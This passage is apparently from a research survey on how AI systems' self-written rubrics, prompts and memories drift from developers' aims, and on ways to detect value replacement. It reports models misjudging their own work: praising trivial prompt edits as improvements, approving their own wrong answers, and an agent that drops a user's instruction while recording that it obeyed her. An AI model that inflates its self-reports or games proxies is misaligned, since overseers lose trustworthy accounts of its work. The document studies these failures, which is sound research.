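Of the four repairs, only RubricArmor searches for omissions before training begins. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves the change. In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the repair added a check on the location.

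The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.1% across nine sets of comparisons, against 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt. Models trained on its rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods for generating rubrics.

Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when a model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, perhaps because some of the resulting criteria penalized good answers. The improvement didn't come simply from longer rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

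### Values the rubric never mentions

RubricArmor can add a criterion for a quality missing from the original rubric, which neither dropout nor grouping the same criteria can do. But it can do so only if the judge already treats the lack of that quality as a defect. If the judge doesn't treat flattery as a defect, the search won't produce a criterion against it. Someone has to supply the missing value, either by writing it down, as Fan and Yoon did with concision, or by choosing a judge that is already sensitive to it.

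Some qualities also can't be seen in a single answer. Suppose an assistant helps a student with algebra every evening by giving him correct, clear and complete solutions. A judge may find no defect in any of them, and they may all get full marks on a rubric. If the student then fails his exam because he never practised, the developer could add a criterion about leaving some of the work to him. But the developer would first have to find out about the exam, and none of these methods collects that kind of evidence.

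## How does drift enter when a system writes its own criteria?

People or separate models supplied the rubrics in those experiments, so the model in training couldn't change them. Some AI systems can now write part of their own standards. An agent might keep notes on what worked, or rewrite the instructions it will read before its next task, without any change to the model's parameters. If those notes or instructions affect what counts as success, they are self-generated criteria. These criteria can drift from the developer's aim even if each change looks like an improvement.

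### What "better" came to mean

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and adopted or discarded it. The run ended when the model declared that no further change was worthwhile or when it reached a limit, normally 20 adopted versions.

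Each model did three runs under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. One instruction set no goal, and another asked the model to make itself happier. The third, the improvement instruction, asked for "a better version of yourself" and let the model decide what "better" meant. Developers who ask only for a helpful assistant also leave the model to interpret its goal, though to a lesser extent.

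The models differed widely in what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short statements of values such as honesty and intellectual humility, and stopped after one or two versions. Grok-4 kept lengthening a list of things to promote, from sustainability to mental health. Gemini-3 Pro invented one persona after another, including an "Agile Strategist" whose philosophy was "Velocity = Direction + Speed." GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400.

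The models also chose their own test questions, so a model's idea of "better" affected the evidence it collected. About a fifth of GPT-5.1's tests in the improvement runs involved a crisis such as self-harm, while GPT-4o, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro wrote almost none. GPT-4o held 162 multi-turn test conversations and never challenged the draft's answers, so a prompt that made the assistant give up correct answers under pressure would have passed.

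Some of the adopted changes were tiny. In one run, GPT-4o's 50th version kept the same eight sections as the 49th but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic," which GPT-4o described as a "remarkable evolution." Grok-4 added "health literacy" to one bullet point and called the result "a genuine step forward." Across all its runs, GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, while Opus adopted 25 of 88. Stroganov searched 631 notes from the improvement runs and found none that mentioned chance as a possible cause of a difference between two test conversations. Someone who read only these notes would believe the assistants were steadily improving.

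### Checking the improvements blind

Stroganov re-tested a sample of the changes to see whether they had improved anything. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then picked the better of the two unlabeled answers. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a result counted only if the same answer won both times.

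| Model | Improvement runs the model ended itself | New version better | Old version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Gemini-3 Pro is missing because its provider no longer offered the model.

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's runs continue to 101 versions. The sample covered changes from the first version to the 96th, and in all 20 comparisons GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse by its own earlier standard. The judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the older prompts had produced.

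Opus did well, but five of its seven wins came from comparing its first prompt with an empty one. Its later changes were tested in only four comparisons, winning two and losing one, so the audit provides little evidence about whether Opus can keep improving itself. Even a first prompt didn't reliably help. Across the five models, it beat the empty prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons and lost in 5.

Because each model judged itself, the audit shows whether a model could detect an improvement in its own answers, not whether users would be better off. An outside judge might have found real differences between GPT-4o's versions, for better or worse. Stroganov also ran each combination of model and instruction only three times. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may assess themselves better.

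The models' value words were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one version dropped an earlier version's vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One of Sonnet's happiness runs ended with a prompt of eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The happiness prompts also tended to stop mentioning users. On average, 31% of the versions in a happiness run mentioned them, compared with 99% in an improvement run.

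These results tell us little about how the models behave, because Stroganov measured the wording of the prompts, apart from the audit's small sample of answers. A trained assistant can help people without the word "help" in its prompt, and a model can flatter users even if its prompt emphasizes honesty. The study is good evidence that these models assessed their own changes unreliably, but it doesn't establish that any of them replaced one value with another.

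### When the author is also the judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) described a model that scored its own answers and then trained on its preferences among them. This can work if the model recognizes a good answer more reliably than it writes one. In the same year, Pan and colleagues studied language models that repeatedly revised essays in response to a language model's feedback. The feedback model's ratings could keep rising while human readers saw no improvement.

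Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a simple calculation that explains the risk. Suppose a system adopts a change only if it passes several checks, and check $j$ wrongly passes a share $\beta_j$ of harmful changes. If the checks make independent mistakes, the share that passes all of them is

$$\beta = \prod_j \beta_j$$

Two checks that each miss 20% of harmful changes will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same changes. A model that reviews its own draft is likely to be closer to the second case, since whatever led it to write a bad criterion may also lead it to approve it.

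Self-grading can still produce real gains. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans, using rubrics that a different model had extracted from published papers. The rubrics gave the grader information that the planner didn't have, which made grading easier than planning. Machine learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgments.

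The self-graded scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from the scores given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have fooled the weaker grader. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

The self-grader also missed a decline in the plans' efficiency. Its scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while the stronger grader's fell. The human experts agreed with the stronger grader, judging the trained model's plans more feasible only 36.4% of the time. But the experts didn't carry out any of the plans, and Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor at predicting which plan will help them, so even the 70% figure is weaker evidence of useful research advice than it may appear.

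A grader without such a rubric has less information to judge by. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these figures because they didn't establish the correct answers in exactly the same way for each model.

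An obvious remedy is to bring in a different or stronger judge. Asadolahi and colleagues tried several on Haiku's answers. For each, they calculated how well its scores matched the truth and how closely its errors followed the errors in Haiku's own grades:

| Second check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, told to be adversarial | 0.22 | 0.36 |
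| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The researchers conclude that the judges share Haiku's blind spots and that looking things up is a more independent check. Their figures don't fully establish the shared blind spots, because both kinds of error are calculated by subtracting the same true value from a score. The two will therefore usually correlate somewhat even if the second judge guesses at random.

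When the researchers used the retrieved evidence to lower suspicious scores, the correlation between Haiku's stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.81. Using GPT-5.4 instead raised it only to 0.32. But these were factual questions with answers one can look up. A developer can't easily find an equally independent check on advice about whether a man should cut off his brother, because no reference work contains the answer.

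### Criteria that shift with the outputs

Human graders change their standards too. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described "criteria drift" among people evaluating language models' outputs. People need criteria to grade the outputs, but they also find out which criteria they want by grading. A teacher may start a pile of essays intending to mark the argument and the grammar, and realize by the tenth that she also cares whether students quote their sources fairly.

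This is often an improvement, and the teacher can go back and mark the first nine again. An AI system that revises its criteria may never return to its earlier outputs. Its own outputs also prompt the revision, so habits in its writing can become standards. Suppose an assistant's answers have gradually become longer, and it reviews the best of them to find what they have in common. It might add "gives full background" to its criteria. The next answers would then be longer still, and a two-line answer would be judged bad even when the person wanted only two lines.

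### New versions with new standards

Once a system adopts new criteria, it can use them to judge the next change. Suppose version 5 of an assistant's rubric favours warmth slightly more than version 4 did. The assistant may then use version 5 to approve a version 6 that it would have rejected under version 4. Each change only has to meet the criteria in force at the time, so the rubric can drift away from the original through a series of approved changes.

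Drift depends on whether the grader stays fixed during training. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the grader was a frozen copy, so training the planner couldn't change how strict the grading was. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the model being trained also graded its own answers, so its standards could change along with them.

Stroganov's models fall somewhere between, since their prompts changed but their parameters didn't. The audit gives a rough indication of how much the prompts affected judgment, because Stroganov used one judge with the old prompt and another with no self-written prompt. Excluding comparisons in which the old prompt was empty, which made the judges identical, the two agreed on 51 of 60. Some of the nine disagreements probably reflect chance. So the self-written prompts seem to have changed the models' verdicts only modestly, perhaps because the verdicts still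 depended mostly on the underlying training. That would be less reassuring for a system that also retrains itself on its verdicts.

### How small revisions add up

Some kinds of revision are safe to repeat. If every change is a specification in Richardson's sense, anything that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. With $S(p_n^*)$ as the set of acts that satisfy version $n$ without exceptions, the sets are nested:

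$$S(p_{20}^*) \subseteq S(p_{19}^*) \subseteq \dots \subseteq S(p_0^*)$$

After 20 revisions, an answer that meets the latest criteria still meets the original ones, though the criteria may have become too narrow to be much use, like the rule about correcting spelling.

"Close enough" has no such guarantee. Consider four versions of the top score in a rubric:

1. The user could carry out the task after reading this.
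2. The user would know what to do next.
3. The user would feel confident about what to do next.
4. The user would feel confident.

A busy reviewer could accept each step as a small change in wording. But the last version would give full marks to an answer that encouraged a man to invest his savings in a hopeless business, and the first version was never meant to reward that kind of answer.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each revision flips a share $p$ of yes-or-no verdicts, chosen independently each time. Let $a_n$ be the share of verdicts that match the original after $n$ revisions. A verdict will match after the next revision if it matches now and doesn't flip, or if it differs now and flips back:

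$$a_{n+1} = (1-p)\,a_n + p\,(1-a_n), \qquad a_n = \frac{1 + (1-2p)^n}{2}$$

If each revision flips 5% of verdicts, agreement with the original falls to 80% after five revisions and 67% after ten. After 20 it is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9^{20}}{2} \approx 0.56$$

That is barely better than a coin toss. Yet a reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would see 95% agreement every time.

Real revisions are unlikely to be independent, and this can make the drift either faster or slower. The table keeps the 5% per revision but changes which verdicts flip:

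| Which verdicts flip | Agreement with the original after 20 revisions |
|---|---|
| The same borderline 5% each time, back and forth | 100% |
| A random 5% each time | 56% |
| A different 5% each time, with none flipping back | 0% |

Verdicts on borderline cases probably flip more easily than verdicts on clear ones, which would limit the damage. But the same model usually writes every revision, so its tendencies may push the criteria in one direction. For example, GPT-5.1's prompts grew far longer over the improvement runs instead of fluctuating around one length. An outside check that restores some of the original verdicts would reduce the drift.

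The amount of rewriting doesn't predict $p$ well. In GPT-4o's improvement runs, about 30% of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new, but GPT-4o couldn't tell the resulting answers apart. Changing only "could" to "would feel" might flip many more verdicts.

### A summary in place of the original

An agent that works on many tasks can't keep everything it has read in its context, so developers often give it a memory that stores notes or past solutions as text and looks up the relevant ones later. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how repeated summarizing can distort what the memory holds. An error that the agent writes back into its memory can affect many later answers, whereas an error in looking up a fixed document affects one.

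Suppose a woman tells an agent, "Keep it short when I'm at work, but always warn me if I'm about to make a mistake." The agent first stores this as "prefers short answers, wants warnings about mistakes." The next time it tidies its notes, it shortens this to "prefers short answers." If she is later about to send a contract with a wrong figure, the agent may say nothing and record that it respected her wishes. Nobody decided to drop her request for warnings, and the agent no longer has her original words, which would show that it was missing. Lam and colleagues offer a conceptual framework rather than an experiment, so how often agents lose instructions this way remains an open question.

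Asadolahi and colleagues analyse what happens when an agent's memory contains inflated scores. In one version of their model, the chance of retrieving an entry with score $Q$ is proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where a lower $T$ means a stronger preference for high scores. Suppose the memory holds 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and $T = 0.5$. If the right answers score 1 and the wrong ones 0, the agent retrieves a wrong one about 1.5% of the time. If the wrong answers also score 1, that rises to 10%. Inflated scores can do harm even if the agent searches only by similarity, because it may trust a retrieved answer more if the answer is labelled a success.

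Wrong memories can then cause new errors, some of which the agent will also approve and store. Suppose an agent with no wrong memories gets 40% of its tasks wrong, and approves 40% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If wrong memories caused no new errors, 23% of the approved answers would be wrong. Now suppose the error rate is $0.4 + 0.38p$, where $p$ is the share of approved memories that are wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated the 0.38 from an agent that writes database queries; the other inputs are invented. The share of wrong memories then settles at about 33%, and the agent gets 53% of its tasks wrong.

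The same database agent shows that memory can still help when its scores are inflated. The agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly with self-graded memories and 52.4% with no memory. Lowering the scores of suspicious memories, without using the correct answers, raised accuracy to 56.9%, so the inflation had reduced the benefit of memory.

An agent can draw the wrong lesson from a task even when its score is accurate. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose memory systems were told whether each task had really succeeded, but not that the agents worked in a web browser and couldn't run code. The memory systems often saved advice to use an API, a way for programs to exchange data directly. That advice was sensible in general but useless to these agents, and it may have distracted them from methods that would have worked.

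Ye and colleagues also found that task order mattered. With tasks in the usual order, roughly from easy to hard, one of the two memory methods raised the success rate on a web benchmark by 1.5 percentage points, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. With the tasks shuffled, agents with memory did 4.5 points worse than agents without it. Describing the environment more clearly and giving the memory system rubrics and feedback recovered 31% of the loss, so missing information was probably part of the problem, but most of the loss remains unexplained.

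A lesson can also be correct where the agent learned it and harmful elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues tested an agent that repaired programs and saved short instructions for itself. When it applied an instruction from one type of task to every type, its average score was 0.713, below the 0.775 of an agent that never updated its instructions. When it used the same instruction only for the type of task that had produced it, the score was 0.816. An assistant that learned from programmers to leave out explanations could likewise become less helpful to students.

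### What fills the space a metric leaves open

Even if developers stop an agent from changing its official score, that score leaves many of the agent's choices open. A test score may show that one program works better than another, but not whether the agent should redesign the program or adjust it slightly. The agent has to make such choices based on its general instructions and existing tendencies.

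*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested this by changing a few lines of an agent's instructions. On each of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square, the agent used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions. Each set of instructions expressed one of four broad types of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The instructions for openness to change, for instance, told the agent to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe small adjustment, while conservation was the opposite value. The researchers also ran the agent with no values and with irrelevant text of about the same length. They did ten runs of each kind on every task.

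The values affected the scores. With scores from all tasks on a common scale and ties ignored, a run with openness beat a run with no values about 69% of the time, while a run with conservation did so only about 37% of the time. The irrelevant text made no clear difference overall. The agents also wrote programs that differed in size, complexity and approach, although they were all working toward the same score.

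In this experiment, the researchers chose the values and restored them at the start of every session. If an agent could edit them, it could change what it builds without touching the official measure, and a developer who checked only the scoring rule would find nothing wrong. The experiment used coding tasks, but a helpfulness score for an assistant that advises people leaves similar choices open. Two answers may both score 8 out of 10, even though one leaves the user better able to handle the problem next time and the other brings her back to the assistant.

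### When self-written criteria are better than the measure

Drift away from an external measure is bad only if the measure was good. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for high user ratings. If the assistant is then asked to write its own criteria for good advice, it might include "points out serious flaws in the user's plan." Following that criterion could lower its ratings but help people more. Models have learned from a lot of writing about what good doctors, teachers and friends do, so they may sometimes be able to describe help better than ratings measure it.

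There is some evidence that models can write good criteria. Goel and colleagues used rubrics written by a model, and experts judged 84% of the items necessary for a good plan. However, the model had published papers to work from and was writing criteria for another model's work. When Stroganov gave models no goal, several wrote safety language into their prompts without being asked, and every mention of harm was about avoiding it or supporting someone in a crisis. That is mildly encouraging, although nothing was pushing the models to write anything else.

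Liang and colleagues come closest to testing correction directly. When they let agents revise their assigned values, the agents with the worst-performing values did better, but those with the best-performing values did worse. If the agents had been identifying and repairing harmful values, we would expect the good values to survive. A simpler explanation is that the agents rewrote whatever they received toward the model's usual preferences, which helped those that had started with something worse. Values the researchers drew from the AI literature also gave no detectable improvement over having none.

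Correcting a bad measure and drifting away from a good one can look the same to the system. In both cases, its criteria favour an answer that the external measure scores poorly, and it can write a plausible explanation. People faced a similar choice when the thermometer disagreed with touch, and they had other evidence that the thermometer was right. For the assistant that criticizes business plans, the equivalent evidence would be what happened to the businesses. If the plans it criticized failed much more often than the ones it praised, the developer would have good reason to trust its criterion over the ratings.

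## How can a replacement be detected or prevented?

A developer could check an assistant's business advice fairly directly against records of which businesses failed. Most values have no such record, so detecting a replacement usually takes several kinds of indirect evidence.

Suppose a company tells its algebra tutor, a language model, to "foster understanding" and trains it using students' scores on a five-question quiz given right after each lesson. Over a year the average score rises from 62% to 81%, and the company announces that its students understand algebra better. Four tests could help show whether success now means understanding or a high quiz score. Researchers have used versions of these tests on other systems, but the case for combining them rests on reasoning rather than a trial.

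### Cases where the quiz and understanding disagree

The company can write test cases in which the quiz score and understanding are best served by different actions, note in advance which action serves which, and then test the tutor on them. Suppose a student asks why multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses the sign, ten minutes before a quiz that only asks her to solve inequalities. Drilling the rule would probably raise her score. Showing her on a number line that 2 < 3 but −2 > −3 would answer her question but leave less time for practice.

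If the tutor drills her, the company should run the case again and tell the tutor that no quiz will follow. If it now draws the number line, it was evidently able to explain the point, and the quiz made the difference. If it drills her again, the cause is less clear. It may be pursuing scores out of habit, or it may just be bad at explaining.

A clean result can also mislead. If the tutor favours the quiz in 10% of such cases, the chance that 20 randomly chosen cases all look fine is

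$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

With 50 cases the chance falls to about 0.5%. But the cases developers think of are not a random sample, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The company's idea of the right action may also be wrong, since some students need practice before an explanation is useful to them. Having several teachers label the cases first would reduce that risk.

### Several measures of the same value

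The company could also measure understanding in other ways, choosing methods that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Suppose it gets these results from comparable groups of students:

| Measure | Before training | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz right after the lesson | 62% | 81% |
| Similar problems six weeks later | 48% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar problems | 35% | 31% |
| Explaining the method aloud, out of 5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

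Almost all of the gain is on the measure the company trained on, which suggests the tutor has learned to prepare students for the quiz. If all four measures had risen, the company would have much better grounds for its announcement. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, lists agreement across instruments as one sign that a quantity, such as temperature or electric current, has been measured successfully.

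Agreement between measures is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Scores on four multiple-choice tests from one question bank would probably rise together even if none of the tests measured understanding. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a student who understands the math may fail an unfamiliar word problem because they read poorly. If the company starts training on the additional measures, they stop being an independent check.

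### Judges who haven't seen the criteria

For the third test, experienced teachers talk with students for ten minutes each and judge how well each student understands the topic. The teachers don't know the quiz scores or which version of the tutor taught each student. They also don't know the rubric, because a teacher who knows that it gives points for worked examples may start counting them. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the preferred model changed when the judges no longer had the rubric.

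Reading transcripts of lessons would be cheaper than meeting students but riskier. Balepur and colleagues found that people are poor at telling which plan will help them, and teachers may be no better at telling which lesson helped someone else. Even in conversation, a teacher may mistake a fluent student for one who understands. Teachers who have spent years preparing classes for exams may also have come to judge understanding by exam performance, in which case they would agree with the quiz for a bad reason. At least two teachers should judge each student. If they disagree with each other as often as with the quiz, the company can't learn much about the quiz from their verdicts.

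### The old standard as a blind judge

The last test works only if the company can still run its original standard, including the rubric, the judge model and the judge's instructions. The company pairs lessons from the first and current versions of the tutor and removes anything that identifies the version. The original judge then picks the better lesson in each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Stroganov audited self-written prompts in a similar way, but here the comparison should go back to the first version, because small changes can each look harmless even when they add up to a large one.

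Suppose the first rubric gave its top score if "the student can say why the method works", while the ninth gives it if "the student is ready for the quiz". The original judge prefers the older lesson in 70 of 100 pairs, and the current judge prefers the newer one in 80. The standard has changed, but perhaps for the better. The first rubric might have penalized tutors for letting students struggle, and the company might have been right to fix that. If so, it should be able to point to the lessons on which the two judges disagree and defend the new verdicts.

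The original judge may also overrate lessons that use tricks not found in the early ones. It can't reveal a replacement that happened before the first version. If the company adopted quiz scores on the first day, the old and new standards will match even though both are wrong. The teachers' judgements or the six-week test could still expose the problem.

### The circularity objection

All four tests seem to assume that somebody can already recognize understanding. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this makes detection circular for complex values. To measure how far a proxy is from the true objective, developers would have to formalize that objective, but they use proxies because they can't. If they had a reliable measure of the gap, they could use it to build a better proxy. LaCroix concludes that for sufficiently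 complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is "impossible in principle."

LaCroix makes an exception for simple, well-specified tasks. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, to its narrow target. The tutor's goal, "foster understanding", is not narrow, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

They could also reply that a measure can be good enough for checking a proxy but far too slow for training. An hour's interview with an experienced teacher may reveal a lot about what a student understands. The company could afford this for 50 students but not for a million lessons, so it could know that the quiz is poor and still have nothing better to train on directly. LaCroix could correctly answer that the interview is only another proxy.

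The stronger reply is that people can judge cases without a definition. If a student reverses every sign correctly but thinks that −5 is greater than −2, her teacher can see that the student is missing something. The teacher doesn't need a theory of understanding to see this, and one clear counterexample is enough, as with the inclusion test. LaCroix may therefore be right about degrees of misalignment even if the tests can expose clear failures.

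The objection still applies where competent people disagree. If a student can solve unfamiliar problems but can't explain her method, some teachers would say she understands it and others would say she doesn't. The company can't determine by testing which teachers to follow. LaCroix thinks this is typical, because a system can only be aligned relative to particular people, so we have to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be sacrificed.

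### Correcting a measure step by step

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists got out of a similar circle, in which checking a thermometer seems to require another thermometer already known to be right. As in Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first checked thermometers against touch and later corrected touch by the thermometer. In the nineteenth century, Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by testing whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another, which did not require knowing any true temperature.

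The tutoring company could do the same, starting with students whom nearly all teachers judge alike and designing an oral test that reproduces those judgements. The test might then show that some fluent students whom the teachers had rated highly can't solve new problems. The teachers might lower those ratings, so neither they nor the test would have to be right at the start.

However, Ohnesorge's history of earthquake scales shows that repeatedly correcting a measure can itself end in a replacement. Early scales measured intensity, or how strongly an earthquake shook a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria that included seismograph readings and "general panic." Residents sent in reports, and the resulting maps helped locate faults and areas at risk. But the criteria didn't always rise together, and nobody could say whether the difference between levels 3 and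 5 was as large as the difference between levels 7 and 9.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single magnitude:

$$M = \log_{10} \frac{A}{A_0(d)}$$

Here $A$ is the largest amplitude on a seismogram at distance $d$ from the epicentre, and $A_0(d)$ is the amplitude of a standard shock at that distance. A tenfold increase in amplitude adds one unit. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale tied the number to the physical mechanism at the source and gave a reasonable approximation of the energy released. Seismologists could now compare earthquakes across the world and use the results to study the Earth's interior. But the meaning of "earthquake size" had changed, and the new numbers were of little use for mapping which areas were in danger. Seismologists had to revive intensity scales for that purpose in the twenty-first century.

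This was progress for a physicist, but not for a resident who wanted to know whether her street was safe, because the better measure was of something else. The tutoring company could likewise refine an algebra test until it was stable and precise but no longer had much to do with what teachers wanted for their students. To avoid this, the company has to compare each new version of the test with the original purpose as well as with the previous version.

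### Giving the original statement authority

One proposal for preventing a replacement is to keep the original statement of the value and let it overrule the measures. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, includes a version of this idea. The document takes precedence over any guideline that conflicts with it, and Anthropic says that its principles should be able to explain each specific guideline. Under such a system, an engineer who wanted to add a quiz-based rule to the tutor's rubric would have to explain how the rule serves understanding.

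But the company can also change the statement. Anthropic says that if a guideline conflicts with the constitution, it will work to update the constitution rather than keep inconsistent guidance. It also says that if a guideline required clearly unethical or unsafe conduct, that would be a sign it needs revision. Revising either the statement or the guideline can be right. Still, the tutoring company could remove an awkward conflict by changing "foster understanding" to "help students succeed in assessments." Others could challenge that change only if someone had kept the old text and a record of the case that caused the conflict.

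Some evidence suggests that a written statement can settle cases. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a language model that could read the relevant constitution gave the expected answer to 98.3% of 240 sampled test questions. The questions were new, but the researchers designed them so that the constitution determined the answers, and real disputes may be much less clear. The result also applies to a model reading the document, not to one trained on it. OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy, but it didn't prevent the GPT-4o episode.

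### Reviewing each change of criteria

LaCroix wants institutions that keep auditing and correcting systems and that let the people affected contest decisions. He doesn't expect better measures to solve the problem. A company could start by logging every change to its criteria, with the old and new wording, the reason, and at least one case in which the verdict changes. The engineer who replaced "can say why the method works" with "is ready for the quiz" would have to enter a case such as the student who thinks that −5 is greater than −2. A reviewer who saw that case would probably approve the new wording less readily.

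*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) applies a related discipline to long documents that define categories such as harassment. Each rule is included because removing it would leave some boundary case unresolved, so a reviewer can ask which case any given rule resolves.

A log of wording can still miss important changes. If the company replaces its judge with a newer model, the verdicts may shift even though the rubric stays the same, so the company should also rerun a fixed set of cases whenever it changes the model. LaCroix argues for this kind of oversight but does not test it.

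### Letting stakeholders choose the measure

Several philosophers want the people affected by a measure to help choose it. Ohnesorge describes their proposals but disagrees with them. Anna Alexandrova defends polls about the values built into a measure, such as an online survey in which British citizens could judge different measures of well-being. She and Mark Fabian also worked with a British charity whose beneficiaries helped define well-being and choose the questions. In a project with a Canadian mental health provider, Duque, Tal and Barbic aimed to have scientists, staff and participants revise such choices together in light of results. Andrew Schroeder would instead follow the values of the general public, because he thinks measures tailored to particular groups could undermine trust in science.

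Ohnesorge objects that these proposals all assume a sound quantitative scale can be reached by many routes, one for each group's values. Seismologists got such a scale only by setting aside what residents cared about. People who want both a sound scale and a measure that reflects stakeholders' values may therefore have to give up one of them.

This is a serious objection to claims of precision, but it covers less than his paper's title suggests. Ohnesorge uses "quantification" to mean justifying a scale on which equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Teachers who only say which of two lessons was better don't need such a scale, but averaging rewards requires something like it, because an average treats a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 as equal to a rise from 0.6 to 0.8. Ohnesorge also relies mainly on one case, in which the residents' reports were useful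 for decades without meeting his standard.

A bigger difficulty for preventing replacement is that stakeholders may choose the proxy. Parents whose children face an entrance exam might well prefer quiz scores to understanding. The change would then at least be open, and students or teachers could argue against it. The pilot projects show that groups can carry out such procedures, but not that the resulting measures are better. Ohnesorge notes that the scales of well-being and mental health haven't passed the tests that established temperature.

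### Richer representations of value

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that representing values as preferences is a large part of the problem. A preference records that someone chose one thing over another, but not whether they did so from conviction, habit, addiction or social pressure.

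Edelman and colleagues also criticize values written as plain text. In their example, the instruction "be helpful to users" doesn't settle whether an assistant should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts. They want "thick models of value", which constrain what counts as a value and represent how values support or improve on one another.

Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice. The method keeps the criteria that people care about for their own sake and drops those that are only means to something else. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. The combined judgements form a graph that shows which values participants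 consider wisest in that context.

For the tutor, a teacher might say that she watches for moments when a student notices his own mistake. "Raises quiz scores" should fail the filter, because a quiz score is valuable only as a sign of learning or a means to something else. This could stop the replacement before training begins, if the interviewer applies the filter well.

The available evidence is about whether people accept the process. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is impressive for a method that asked about subjects such as abortion, but people can consider a process fair even if it doesn't produce a better assistant. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical."

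### Broad principles and judgement

Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement rather than rely on strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it keeps. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it keeps a few absolute ones for the most serious dangers. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for. A tutor with the rule "finish with five practice questions" would assign them even to a student who had just understood the topic for the first time and wanted to talk about it.

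Anthropic also warns that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour far outside the rule's subject. For example, a model might learn to recommend professional help whenever a user discusses emotions, even when this isn't in the user's interest. It might then generalize that it is an entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs. If so, training the tutor on quizzes might change how it treats a discouraged student in a conversation with no quiz, and a bad proxy would be more harmful than its subject matter suggests. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, and the constitution includes no experiment to support it.

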